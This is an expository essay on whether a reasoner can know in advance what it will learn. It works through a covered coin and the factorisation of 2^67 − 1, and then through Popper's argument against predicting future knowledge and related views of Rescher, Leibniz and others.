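# Can a reasoner know in advance what it will come to know?

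## What it means to know in advance what one will learn

People often know that they are about to learn something. A patient who gives blood on Monday may know that the laboratory will send a result by Friday. Whether anyone can also know in advance *what* they will learn is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and for epistemic logic, which studies knowledge with formal models. A person who knew today exactly what they will learn tomorrow would seem to know it already, and so would have nothing to learn. Karl Popper used this idea to argue that nobody can predict future knowledge.

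The idea is hard to judge because "what they will learn" can mean several things, some of which people foresee every day. A single case helps distinguish them.

### A coin and a number

Suppose someone tossed a coin on Wednesday and put a cup over it before anyone could look. On Friday an agent (in logic, anyone or anything that can have knowledge) will lift the cup and see how the coin landed. The agent will also finish a long calculation that day, which checks whether the number N = 2^67 − 1 is prime, meaning that no whole numbers divide it except 1 and N. What can the agent know on Thursday about what it will know on Friday?

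N is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. According to PrimePages' *193707721*, Marin Mersenne claimed that N was prime, and in 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that it is composite, a product of smaller whole numbers, without finding any of those numbers. Cole (1903) gave the factors in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*: N = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. So for 27 years, a mathematician could know that N had smaller factors without knowing what they were.

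The coin and the number differ in two ways. If the coin landed heads, that is a contingent truth, because it could have landed tails. That N is composite is a necessary truth, like every theorem of arithmetic, so N could not have been prime. The agent's ignorance on Thursday is also different in the two cases. It has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but it can work out that N is composite from the definition of N and the rules of arithmetic, which it already has. It has just not yet done the calculation.

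There are at least five things about Friday that the agent might try to predict.

| What the agent predicts | The coin | The number N |
|---|---|---|
| That it will settle a question | "I will know how the coin landed" | "I will know whether N is prime" |
| Which answer it will know | "I will know that it landed heads" | "I will know that N is composite" |
| What the candidate answers are | Heads or tails | Prime or composite |
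| How confident it will be | "Almost certain, one way or the other" | "Almost certain, unless I doubt my arithmetic" |
| Which questions will arise | "Was the coin a fair one?" | "If N is composite, what are its factors?" |

Most of these predictions are ordinary. On Thursday the agent can know that, barring accidents, it will have both results, because the cup will come off and the calculation has only a few steps left. Only predicting the answer itself seems to give the agent the result early.

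### Knowing that one will know, and knowing which

"I know that I will know the result" does not mean the same as "I know which result I will know". The difference depends on what logicians call knowing whether. To know whether p is to know that p or to know that not-p, whichever is true. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang, 2016), a survey of logics for such expressions, contrasts this with knowing the sentence "p or not-p", which is true whatever the facts are. If a coin has landed under a cup, anyone can know that it landed heads or did not, but only someone who has looked under the cup knows whether it landed heads.

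We can state the contrast exactly in symbols. Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and ○φ means that φ holds at the next moment, which here is Friday. Let p be "the coin landed heads", and let ∨ mean "or" and ¬ mean "not".

- K○(Kp ∨ K¬p): the agent knows that on Friday it will know whether the coin landed heads.
- K○Kp ∨ K○K¬p: either the agent knows that on Friday it will know that the coin landed heads, or it knows that on Friday it will know that the coin did not.

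The only change is in the position of "or". If it falls inside what the agent knows on Thursday, the agent has foreseen that the question will be settled, whereas if it falls outside, the agent has foreseen the answer. Questions with "who" and "what" have the same structure. A detective can know that someone committed the murder without knowing who did, and the mathematicians of the 1880s likewise knew that N had factors without knowing what they were.

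Foreseeing the answer raises a problem because of factivity, the principle that if someone knows p, then p is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) treats this principle as uncontroversial. Cole reports that Lucas's calculations indicated that 2^89 − 1, like N, was composite. The number is in fact prime, so by this principle Lucas could not have known that it was composite, however good his reasons were.

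Now suppose that on Thursday the agent knows that on Friday it will know that the coin landed heads. By factivity, it will know this on Friday, and so, by factivity again, the coin did land heads. The agent also knows that nobody can know a falsehood, so it can reason the same way and conclude on Thursday that the coin is lying heads up. Lifting the cup will therefore teach it nothing about the coin. The argument assumes that the agent draws this conclusion and that the coin stays as it is until Friday, and both assumptions seem modest.

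The same reasoning doesn't undermine the prediction that the agent will know whether the coin landed heads. Factivity then implies only that the coin either landed heads or did not, which the agent already knew.

The agent can correctly say that it will know the true result, but that doesn't tell it which result is true. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* shaped epistemic logic, considered answers of this sort. In a similar example from Wang, someone who asks who gave the first speech learns little from the reply "the first speaker". Hintikka required that the person asking also know who the description picks out. If the coin landed heads, "the side the coin landed on" picks out heads, but an agent who has only that description still has to look at the coin.

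A more radical reply is that nobody can know on Thursday even that the question will be settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a view, which medieval philosophers took from Aristotle, that statements about contingent future events are not yet true or false. The agent may fall ill or decide to leave the cup alone. If "I will know the result" is not yet true, then by factivity nobody yet knows it. W. V. O. Quine rejected this kind of reasoning because it gives up the law that every proposition is either true or false. Another reason to set the view aside here is that it would rule out knowledge of all contingent future events, such as a train's departure, so it does not explain what is special about foreseeing one's own learning.

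### Knowledge as what the agent can rule out

Epistemic logic gives "nothing left to learn" a definite sense by treating knowledge as the elimination of possibilities. An agent knows p if p is true in every possibility that the agent cannot rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic gives the example of Zoe, who wonders what is in a yard that she can hear but not see. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, which makes four possibilities. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact, the yard contains a hen and no dog. Zoe hears the hen, which rules out the two possibilities without one, but she cannot tell which of the other two is actual. She therefore knows that there is a hen, because both remaining possibilities contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog. She also knows that she does not know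 there is a dog, because she lacks that knowledge in both possibilities.

The coin example works the same way. On Thursday the agent has two possibilities open, heads and tails, and on Friday seeing the coin will rule out one of them. The sentence "on Friday I will know whether it landed heads" is true in both possibilities, because the agent will see the coin either way, so the agent knows it on Thursday. "On Friday I will know that it landed heads" is true only in the heads possibility. The agent cannot rule out tails on Thursday, so it does not know this. The model therefore gives the same result as the informal reasoning, which is that the agent can foresee that it will learn how the coin landed but cannot foresee the answer.

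The model gives a strange result for N. Because N is composite, there is no possible situation in which it is prime. That leaves two possibilities on Thursday, heads with N composite and tails with N composite. Since N is composite in both, the definition implies that the agent already knows this on Thursday, even though it hasn't finished the calculation.

This is an instance of logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including all logical truths. It holds in the model because an agent there knows whatever is true in every open possibility, and the logical consequences of those truths are also true in every open possibility.

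Hintikka recognized from the start that this differs from ordinary knowledge, since a person may know p and fail to see that q follows from it, particularly when both are complicated. Logicians have since built theories of agents that are not logically omniscient. The simple model suits the coin but cannot represent what the agent will learn about N. The informal argument from factivity applies to both. If an agent knew on Thursday that it would know on Friday that N is composite, it could already infer that N is composite and stop calculating.

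### Confidence, candidate answers and new questions

This model treats knowledge as all or nothing, but much of what people expect to gain from evidence is a change in confidence. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. On Thursday the agent's credence that the coin landed heads is presumably 1/2. By Friday evening it will be close to 1 or close to 0, and the agent can know this in advance. At least in practice, people can also have credences in mathematical claims, including high credences in necessary truths that no one has yet proved. Cole, for example, describes a test in which repeated failure to obtain certain primes as remainders leaves "a strong presumption amounting almost to certainty" that a number is composite.

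Foreseeing that one will be confident of an answer differs from foreseeing that one will know it, because knowledge is factive and confidence is not. Suppose the agent learns on Thursday that a conjuror will be at the table on Friday and will make it feel certain of heads, whatever the coin shows. The agent then knows what its credence will be but has learned nothing about the coin. An agent that trusts its future self is in a different position, but it still needs a principle other than factivity to get from "I will be confident of heads" to "I should be confident of heads now".

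The candidate answers are often clear from the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes an approach, going back to Charles Hamblin, on which a question presents a choice among the propositions that count as answers to it. Theorists disagree about which replies should count, but there is little room for disagreement about "Is N prime?", which has two answers. With "What are the prime factors of N?", the agent can say that an answer must be a list of primes whose product is N, but it cannot go through the candidates in any reasonable time.

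Even so, a reasoner who foresees that it will have an answer can also know a good deal about that answer without yet knowing what it is. Before Cole had either factor, he knew that each must leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 when divided by 1608, and both do. He had also searched the first sixteen million natural numbers without finding a factor, so he knew both were larger than that.

A list of candidates can also be wrong. Many questions have a presupposition, something that must be true for the question to have a correct answer. "Heads or tails?" presupposes that the coin came to rest on one of its faces. If the agent lifts the cup and finds the coin propped on its edge against the side, it will learn something that was not on Thursday's list.

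Partial knowledge also helps with an older, related puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. In the passage that Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3* reprints, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something he does not know, and how he would recognise it if he found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic paradoxes, the natural reply is that an inquirer is only partly ignorant. For example, a ten-year-old who cannot spell "February" may know enough to find it in a dictionary. But Meno's puzzle is about seeking an answer, not predicting it. The agent with the covered coin knows where to look and will recognise the answer at once, but still cannot say on Thursday what the answer will be.

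The questions that will arise are the hardest of the five to list. Some are easy to foresee. An agent who expects N to be composite, for example, also expects to wonder about its factors. Others depend on ideas the agent may not have. Cole's search relied on quadratic remainders, the remainders that square numbers leave on division by N, and someone who had never heard of them could not have planned to ask which small primes were among them. Standard epistemic logic leaves such cases out, because the logician fixes the full list of basic propositions before building the model. Zoe's model includes propositions about a hen and a dog but none about a fox, so nothing she hears from the yard can lead her to wonder about one.

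## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

The best-known argument against predicting future knowledge comes from the preface that Popper, a philosopher of science, wrote for *The Poverty of Historicism* when it appeared as a book in 1957. Popper used "historicism" for social theories that claim to discover laws of historical development and to foretell the next stages of history from them, which is not how historians usually use the word. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, Popper thought that the book itself had shown only that historicism was a poor method. The preface outlines what he considered a refutation. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out its five steps, which run roughly as follows:

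1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore, there can be no science of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore, historicists are aiming at something impossible, and historicism collapses.

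The argument depends mostly on step two, which the preface does little to support. Popper wrote that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He found this convincing in itself but accepted that it was not a logical proof. He had also worked out a formal proof that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods, but the short argument does not use it. W. H. Walsh, who reviewed the book in 1960, remembered Gilbert Ryle making the same claim about self-prediction in a lecture at Oxford in 1938 or 1939.

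### What Popper wanted to refute

One of Popper's main targets was Marxism. As McDonough describes Marx's theory, class conflict breaks feudalism down into capitalism and capitalism into socialism, without skipping a stage. Marx compared this law of social change to Newton's laws of motion. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (Macdonald, 1995) describes Popper's political aim as removing the intellectual support for revolutionaries who believed that they knew where history was going and had only to clear its path.

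Popper accepted that social scientists can make conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". In an example from McDonough, an economist predicts how fast an economy will grow over the next year if the government makes certain tax cuts, barring catastrophes. Popper rejected prophecy about history, which has no "if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought scientists could make unconditional predictions only in special cases. Astronomers can predict the next eclipse because they combine conditional laws with the information that the conditions hold. The conditions continue to hold because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and Popper thought human societies were nothing like that.

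Thomas Malthus's prediction of mass starvation illustrates the difference between an unconditional prediction and a conditional one. Malthus reasoned from the finite supply of resources and the population growth of his day. McDonough points out that he could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and controlling population. Those discoveries would not have counted against Malthus if he had predicted only that people would starve unless farming methods or population growth changed. The discoveries brought about such changes, and did not show that people would have had enough food without them.

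### Is step two true by definition?

In praise for the book that its publisher Routledge quotes, the journalist Samuel Brittan wrote that the future depends on new knowledge "which by definition we do not have today". Brittan meant this as a point in Popper's favour, but it can also serve as an objection. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper has simply defined future knowledge as what we do not know now but people will know later. This definition implies that nobody has future knowledge now, but not that nobody can predict what people will come to accept. If someone correctly predicts part of what scientists will believe in 2100, the definition only stops that part from counting as future knowledge.

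The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will not know some of the answers in a multiple-choice exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor is right about any such question, but has given the class no reason to think that the exam contains one. Likewise, Popper's definition does not establish that people will ever discover anything unforeseen. The article treats the many unforeseen discoveries of the past as good reason to bet that they will, but that reason comes from experience, not logic.

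Popper could accept part of this. His sentence begins with "if", so it does not assert that knowledge will grow. But he also said he had shown history to be unpredictable "for strictly logical reasons", and logic alone cannot establish that people will keep making discoveries.

Step two rests on slightly more than the definition. As with the covered coin, someone who knew today that people will know a certain theory tomorrow could infer that the theory is true. So if a truth is new tomorrow, nobody who can draw that inference can know today that people will know it. This is a claim about prediction, and it seems correct.

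However, the inference assumes that whatever is known is true, and Popper did not use "knowledge" in this factive sense. As the Mises Wire article notes, he meant roughly what people accept as part of science, mathematics and other disciplines. People accept some falsehoods, so a forecaster can predict that researchers with faulty instruments will accept a certain theory without learning whether the theory is true, as with foreseeing the effect of the conjuror's trick.

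The difference matters because step three depends on what people will accept. A theory changes history when people believe it and act on it, whether or not it is true. So a historicist who could predict which theories people will accept would not need to know which are true. Popper has good grounds for saying that nobody can know today what people will first know tomorrow, but to refute historicism he also needs to show that nobody can predict what people will come to believe.

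### Stating a discovery before anyone makes it

*Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates Popper's argument with the internet. The post suggests that if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery. But a clear idea is not the same as knowledge, because someone in 1957 could have described a worldwide network of computers in some detail without good evidence that engineers would manage to build it or that the public would want it.

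The discovery of Neptune shows that people can have an idea before they know it is true. In the nineteenth century, astronomers could not explain the orbit of Uranus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently concluded that, if Newton's mechanics was exactly right, an unobserved planet would explain the orbit, and they calculated where it should be. Johann Galle then searched from the Berlin Observatory and found it there. Adams and Le Verrier had predicted what Galle would discover and where, but they did not yet have the observation that confirmed it.

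It is debatable whether Adams and Le Verrier *knew* that the planet existed before Galle searched for it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked what would have happened if Galle had found nothing. He thought astronomers would have kept Newton's theory, because they could have blamed the Earth's atmosphere or supposed that asteroids were hiding the planet. Lakatos was arguing that no single observation refutes a theory like Newton's, but his example also suggests that the theory did not guarantee what Galle would see. Adams and Le Verrier had a well-supported conjecture that could still have been wrong, as Lucas's conjecture about 2^89 − 1 was.

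A defender of Popper could protect step two by insisting that Adams and Le Verrier already knew, so that Galle only confirmed their knowledge and nobody predicted future knowledge. But this would not help Popper against the historicist. Adams and Le Verrier still used scientific methods to say what astronomers would soon accept, and if that doesn't count as predicting future knowledge, historicists can make the same kind of prediction without contradicting step two.

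How much work remains after someone states a discovery depends on the subject. Confirming the prediction of Neptune required someone to look through a telescope. In mathematics, there may be almost nothing left to do. If anyone in 1890 had written down Cole's two factors of N, a single multiplication would have shown that they were right. Predicting the content of that discovery would have been practically the same as making it. The same is true of a complete written proof, since a competent reader can check each step without further evidence.

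Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that if we could predict discoveries in detail, we could make them in advance. This is right about Cole's factors but too strong for discoveries that require an observation, as one of Rescher's own examples suggests. The chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, and Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, replied that there was probably no appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Rescher tells the story to show how badly even experts forecast science, but Soddy had published the idea before anyone could know that such a bomb would work.

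Popper's argument is stronger as an argument about ideas. Anyone who predicts that someone will think of a particular theory, and says what the theory is, has already thought of it. The theory is then no longer a future idea, even if nobody has tested it yet. So nobody can state today the content of a theory that people will first think of tomorrow. This is especially clear when the theory uses concepts that nobody has invented yet.

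In *The Open Universe* (1982), Popper considered whether a forecaster could get around this argument by predicting the shapes of the letters that someone will write down, without understanding them. He answered that the forecaster could then write the letters down today, and nothing would stop them from having their effects today. That seems right about the text, but readers would still need to work out what it meant and, unless it contained its own proof, whether it was true.

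### Predicting what other people will learn

When Popper says that "we" cannot anticipate our future knowledge, he could mean one person or a whole society. If he means one person, somebody else can easily make the prediction. Suppose a friend had looked under the cup on Wednesday and seen heads. On Thursday, the friend could know that the agent will know on Friday that the coin landed heads. Similarly, teachers can often know quite precisely what a pupil will have learned by the end of a lesson. These predictions involve no contradiction, because the person making them already has the knowledge and the learner does not.

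A society has no such outsider to consult about its discoveries. If one of its members already knows a result, the discovery has already happened and only its spread is still to come. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that because no scientific predictor can predict its own results, no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. But the spread of existing knowledge also has large effects on history, and the short argument in the preface gives no reason to think this spread is unpredictable. Many people already knew how to read in 1957, for example, and a demographer could have tried to estimate how many more would learn over the next twenty years.

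Popper also objected to predicting what people will accept because a prediction can influence the event it is about, which he called the Oedipus effect. Marx's predictions may be an example. McDonough observes that capitalists could read Marx's account of the faults of capitalism and change their practices to prevent a revolution. A forecaster might try to avoid this by keeping the prediction secret. Popper replied that a forecaster who belongs to the society would then also have to predict that the secret will be kept, which depends partly on what the forecaster learns in the meantime. He also thought that an outsider would need to know almost everything that might bear on a person's thinking to predict that person's new ideas reliably.

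These difficulties are serious for anyone who hopes to predict a century of intellectual history, but they do not rule out every prediction of future knowledge. If the friend tells the agent on Thursday that it will see heads on Friday, it will still see heads. A teacher can also know that a pupil will learn the capital of France without knowing everything in the pupil's mind.

Popper's admirers disagree about how far his argument extends. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, a blog post that quotes Popper heavily, argues against the writer Brett Hall that people predict each other's behaviour all the time. Its example is a prediction that Hall will either rebut the post or publicly change his mind, because he shares Popper's commitment to criticism. As with the covered coin, the prediction is only that one of the two outcomes will happen, so one can make it without knowing which argument Hall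 will find convincing.

### From unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history

Even if step two is true in whatever sense Popper needs, step three does not follow unless the growth of knowledge affects everything about the future that historicists want to predict. Some facts about the future do not depend on what people discover. For example, everyone who will be over 30 in thirty years is alive today, so the number of such people cannot exceed today's world population. A new vaccine or weapon could change how many of them survive but could not raise that upper limit.

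Popper acknowledged in the preface that he had refuted the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. This claim is much weaker than step three, which has no such restriction. The Mises Wire article raises the related objection that people who cannot know all the important developments to come might still know one of them, such as that capitalism is doomed. A follower of Popper could reply that some future discovery might save capitalism, much as discoveries about farming helped prevent the starvation that Malthus expected. This seems a good reply, but it depends on the details of the case. To use Popper's argument against a particular forecast, one has to show that new knowledge could plausibly upset it.

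Other critics have also asked for more than a general argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson (1980) argued that Popper had shown neither that there are no laws of social development nor that we could not know them if there were. Macdonald points to a 1975 article in which Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger defended prediction in the social sciences by considering what type of future knowledge is in question. This approach is promising because different kinds of discovery have very different effects on society. An economist predicting next year's wheat harvest can probably ignore possible new results about prime numbers, but not a possible new pesticide.

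The Marxist philosopher Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, argued that new knowledge is less independent of the rest of history than Popper assumed. Scientific knowledge influences history only when a society accepts it, and Marcuse thought that this happens when the knowledge fits the society's needs and capabilities. He argued that we can observe trends in these needs and capabilities and use them as a basis for prediction. Popper had an answer to this in the main text of the book, where he distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which may stop or reverse when the conditions that produced them change. We therefore cannot predict from a trend in a society's needs alone what that society will do with a discovery that changes those needs.

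This answer creates a difficulty for Popper, however. Step one is that knowledge has strongly influenced history. To conclude anything about the future, Popper also needs knowledge to keep growing and to keep having this influence. The evidence makes that extremely likely, but it is evidence of a trend. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, reconstructed Popper's argument and defended it against some of its critics, but also maintained that it is based on a weak form of historicism. That historicism may lie in step one, a general claim about what drives history that Popper needs to extend to the future. The problem does not defeat the argument, because Popper's obstacle to prediction would disappear if discoveries ended. But Popper does have to make at least one broad prediction about history to argue that others are impossible.

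### How much a forecast can say

Rescher, by contrast, sees no inherent problem in predicting that someone will make a certain discovery, such as the solution to a known problem. He thinks we cannot predict the details of how they will solve it. He also thinks we can predict quite a lot of what will be in future libraries, because people will presumably still know much of what we know now, such as that Caesar crossed the Rubicon and roughly what the speed of sound is.

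He connects this with a general trade-off between how informative a forecast is and how secure it is. Suppose we estimate that a tree is about 25 feet high. We may be quite sure that its height is within 5 feet of that, and virtually certain that it is within 10 feet. We can be completely sure that it is between 1 inch and 100 yards, but that range is of little use to anyone who wants to know the tree's height.

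Part of this trade-off follows from the rules of probability. If a detailed forecast D implies a vaguer forecast V, then V is true whenever D is, so D cannot be the more probable of the two:

P(D) ≤ P(V)

For example, "chemists will find a cheaper way to make this drug within ten years, using an enzyme" cannot be more probable than the same forecast without "using an enzyme". But this does not show how much security we lose by adding the detail. Astronomers predict eclipses in great detail, and their forecasts are still very secure. So Rescher needs a further reason to think that adding detail reduces security especially sharply in forecasts of scientific discoveries.

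One reason Rescher gives is that discoveries often come from research with a different purpose. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak culture of the disease. They fell ill but recovered, and when he later gave them a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. This led Pasteur to a new line of research on protection against disease. Before the accident, even a forecaster who knew all of Pasteur's plans would not have known that he was about to begin this research. The example makes Rescher's view plausible for discoveries of this kind, but it does not show how common they are.

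Rescher also claims that more important innovations are less predictable, because unpredictability is a key part of what makes an innovation important. If so, the claim is partly true by definition and has the same weakness as step two. It also fits some discoveries badly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, people hailed the discovery of Neptune as a triumph for Newton's physics because the planet was where Adams and Le Verrier had calculated it would be.

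## Would a complete list of possible future knowledge be complete knowledge?

A forecaster who cannot say which discovery will come next could try to list every discovery that might. This seems to commit the forecaster to less than a prediction does, because the list does not single out any entry. But the list can also seem to contain too much, because anyone who had all of it would apparently already have all the knowledge on it.

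*Everyday prediction of the growth of knowledge (or is it?)* (2013), a blog post, quotes a reader who reasons in this way about deciding what to study. According to the reader, nobody can know perfectly which path to new knowledge is best. That would require knowing in advance every state of knowledge that people could reach, and people who already had the knowledge "wouldn't need to develop it". The comment moves straight from knowing which states of knowledge are possible to having the knowledge itself. Philosophers do not seem to have given this reasoning a standard form, but we can reconstruct it as follows:

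1. An agent has a complete and correct list of everything that it might come to know.
2. Nobody can know a falsehood.
3. Therefore, everything on the list is true.
4. The agent knows that the list is correct and can work out step 3 for itself.
5. Therefore, the agent already knows everything on the list, so it has all the knowledge it could ever have.

The list is correct if it contains only things the agent might come to know, and complete if it contains all of them. The move from step 4 to step 5 uses what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the closure principle, which is that anyone who knows p and competently deduces q from it also knows q. Some philosophers have questioned this principle in response to other puzzles about knowledge, but here the agent needs only one short inference, from "this entry is on a list of truths" to the entry itself. The encyclopedia's *Fitch's Paradox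 of Knowability* sets out the nearest formal result, which is that if every truth is knowable, then every truth is known, though the proof does not use a list.

Step 3 is harder to assess, because it depends on what "might come to know" means. Suppose that the covered coin did land heads. Three different lists would then have these entries:

| What the list contains | Entries about the coin | Entries about N |
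|---|---|---|
| What the agent will know | "Heads" | "Composite" |
| What the agent knows in at least one possible situation | "Heads" and "tails" | "Composite" |
| What the agent may come to know, as far as it can tell | "Heads" and "tails" | "Composite" and "prime" |

### What the agent will know

If the list contains what the agent will know on Friday, step 3 follows. An agent that knows on Thursday that its list is correct can infer every entry, just as it could infer a single prediction about the coin. Logicians can prove a formal version of this for an agent with full self-prediction, meaning one that already knows, for each thing it will know next, that it will know it.

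The agent does have to know that the list is correct. Suppose it has two lists, one with "heads" and one with "tails", and knows that one of them is correct but not which. It then has a complete and correct list of what it will know, but it still has to lift the cup to find out which list that is.

Even if the agent knows which list is correct, that does not make it omniscient, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* defines as knowing every true proposition. If an agent will only ever find out about the coin and N, its list has two new entries, and it can read both without learning any chemistry. Reading the list would make an agent omniscient only if it was going to become omniscient anyway.

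Truths that change over time also complicate the list. On Friday the agent will know that the cup is now off the coin, but on Thursday this is false. The entry therefore needs a date, such as "the cup is off the coin at noon on Friday". The agent can know that on Thursday, but at noon on Friday it will still learn that noon has come. The philosopher Franz Brentano made a similar point about God. God could know that Brentano was writing down his thoughts only while Brentano was writing them down. Before that, God could know only that Brentano was going to write them down.

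In Norman Kretzmann's parallel example about names, Jones is in hospital with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital, without realising that he is Jones. So an agent with a list of dated entries about named people may still have to learn the current time and its own identity. But this doesn't affect the coin or number examples, because "the coin landed heads on Wednesday" and "N is composite", if true on Thursday, are still true on Friday.

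### What the agent could know

The second list contains everything the agent knows in at least one possible situation. The coin could have landed either way, and the agent would have seen the result either way, so both "heads" and "tails" are on the list. They cannot both be true, so step 3 fails.

The mistake is in how the argument uses factivity. Let ◇φ mean that φ is possible. Factivity holds in every possible situation, so if the agent knows φ in one of them, φ is true in that one:

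◇Kφ → ◇φ

Step 3 needs the stronger claim that if the agent could know φ, then φ is actually true:

◇Kφ → φ

This stronger claim is false for the coin. The agent can infer from the list only that the coin could have landed either way, which it already knew. Similarly, an agent could write down every credence it might have on Friday without finding out how the coin landed.

This answer depends on counting situations in which the past was different. The coin landed on Wednesday, and nobody can change that now. In debates about divine foreknowledge, philosophers sometimes call truths about the past "accidentally necessary", meaning that they could once have turned out false but no longer can. If the list contains only what the agent can still come to know, given everything that has already happened, it will include "heads" and leave out "tails". An agent that knew this could work out how the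 coin had landed. Both answers would stay on the list only if someone were going to toss the coin later.

Many scientific discoveries are like the covered coin in this respect. Neptune existed before Galle found it. A correct list of what astronomers could still learn, given how the solar system actually was, would have included "there is a planet beyond Uranus" and left out "there is no planet beyond Uranus". So a list of possible discoveries is informative about such matters unless it also includes what people would have discovered had the facts been different.

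Psychologists have discussed a related puzzle about Bayesian models of learning, in which a learner begins with a fixed set of hypotheses, gives each a credence and changes the credences as evidence comes in. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, considers the complaint that such a learner doesn't really learn, since the modeller has supplied every hypothesis in advance.

One of Perfors's examples suggests an answer. Bag A contains a black, a red and two yellow jellybeans, and bag B contains two yellow ones. Someone picks a bag, with equal chances, and draws a yellow jellybean from it. A yellow draw is certain from B and has a probability of 1/2 from A, so the probability that the bag is B becomes

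(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

If the person puts the jellybean back and draws yellow twice more in the same way, the probability rises to 8/9. The learner had a complete list of the hypotheses from the start, but needed the draws to tell which bag was more likely.

### Theorems the agent could know

With N, the second list gives a different result. If the agent knows in some possible situation that N is composite, then N is composite in that situation and, because this is not a contingent matter, in the actual one too. In general, if φ is a matter of necessity, so that it is either true in every possible situation or false in all of them, the step that failed for the coin is valid:

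◇Kφ → ◇φ → φ

A correct list therefore contains "N is composite" and not "N is prime". It also contains "193,707,721 divides N", which would have saved Cole much work, and "2^89 − 1 is prime", which Lucas could have used to correct his mistake.

The complete-list argument is therefore sound for necessary truths. An agent that had these entries and knew they were correct would know every necessary truth it could ever know. It would still not know how the coin landed, because the list would include both "heads" and "tails". The list would also not be easy to compile, because deciding whether "N is prime" belongs on it requires finding out whether N is prime.

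The agent might also never be able to know some necessary truths. Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, imagines an ideal knower that starts from certain basic truths and draws every conclusion that follows from them. There may be infinitely many basic truths, but a mechanical procedure could list them. Because they include the basic truths of arithmetic, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some truth of arithmetic doesn't follow from them, so the knower never derives it. If we added that truth to the basic ones, another would still be missing.

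Grim also considers systems that can add or withdraw axioms by trial and error, which makes them more like learners. R. G. Jeroslow showed that if such a system remains consistent, eventually settles on its conclusions and accepts whatever follows from them, it cannot reach every truth of even a fairly simple kind: statements that all numbers have some property that a computer can check for each number separately. So a complete list of what one of these ideal reasoners could know would still leave out some truths of arithmetic.

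On Thursday, an ordinary agent would probably make the third list, which contains everything that, as far as it can tell, it may come to know. It hasn't finished its calculation, so it writes down both "N is composite" and "N is prime". Nobody could ever know the second entry, but the agent can't yet rule it out. It can use the list to plan for both results without knowing which is correct.

A logically omniscient agent could not make this third list, because it can already rule out every situation in which N is prime. An agent that can make the list needs another way to decide how confident to be in each answer before it finishes the calculation.

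### A program that prints every sentence

A list of all the knowledge people could ever write down is easy to make if the list can also include false statements. A short computer program could print every one-character string in some alphabet, then every two-character string, and so on. It would eventually print every theorem and scientific theory that anyone will ever state in that alphabet. Neither the program nor its owner would thereby know any of them, because the printout would contain both "N is prime" and "N is composite", along with a great deal of nonsense.

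In the 1690s Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked out how large such a list would need to be, as Forman explains in *Leibniz on Human Finitude, Progress, and Eternal Recurrence*. Leibniz assumed an alphabet of 24 letters and a person who read ten million letters a day for a thousand years, since no human could take in a longer statement. He calculated that the number of different strings of this length is smaller than a 1 followed by 7.3 trillion zeros, so an enormous but finite book could contain them all. He inferred that if humanity lasted long enough, people would run out of new things to say.

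In *The Total Library* (1939), the writer Jorge Luis Borges described a library of this kind, whose books would include "the detailed history of the future". It would also include vast numbers of false histories. To pick out the true one, a reader would need to know independently what was going to happen.

Forman points out a problem with treating the strings as truths and falsehoods. The same string can mean different things in different languages, and even within one language its truth can depend on context. For example, "The coin landed heads" is true of some tosses and false of others. So Leibniz's book might contain every sentence people could use to state a truth, even if there are infinitely many truths to state.

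Leibniz also limited his claim to what people can put into words. In *The Horizon of Everything Human …*, a fragment Forman translated in 2017, he says there are too few words for all the fine differences between colours, smells or pains. Someone who tastes a new fruit may therefore learn something that is not in the book, if knowing how a fruit tastes counts as knowing a truth.

Perfors uses a similar comparison to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody can acquire a concept by testing hypotheses, because testing a hypothesis requires already having the concepts in it. Fodor concluded that most simple concepts must be innate. Perfors compares the learner to an English typewriter with unlimited paper, which can produce *The Tempest* but not a painting by Vermeer. Every hypothesis the learner can represent is "latent", like a document the typewriter could produce. The hypotheses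 the learner has actually formed are "explicit", like documents already typed, and the learner can compare and test only these.

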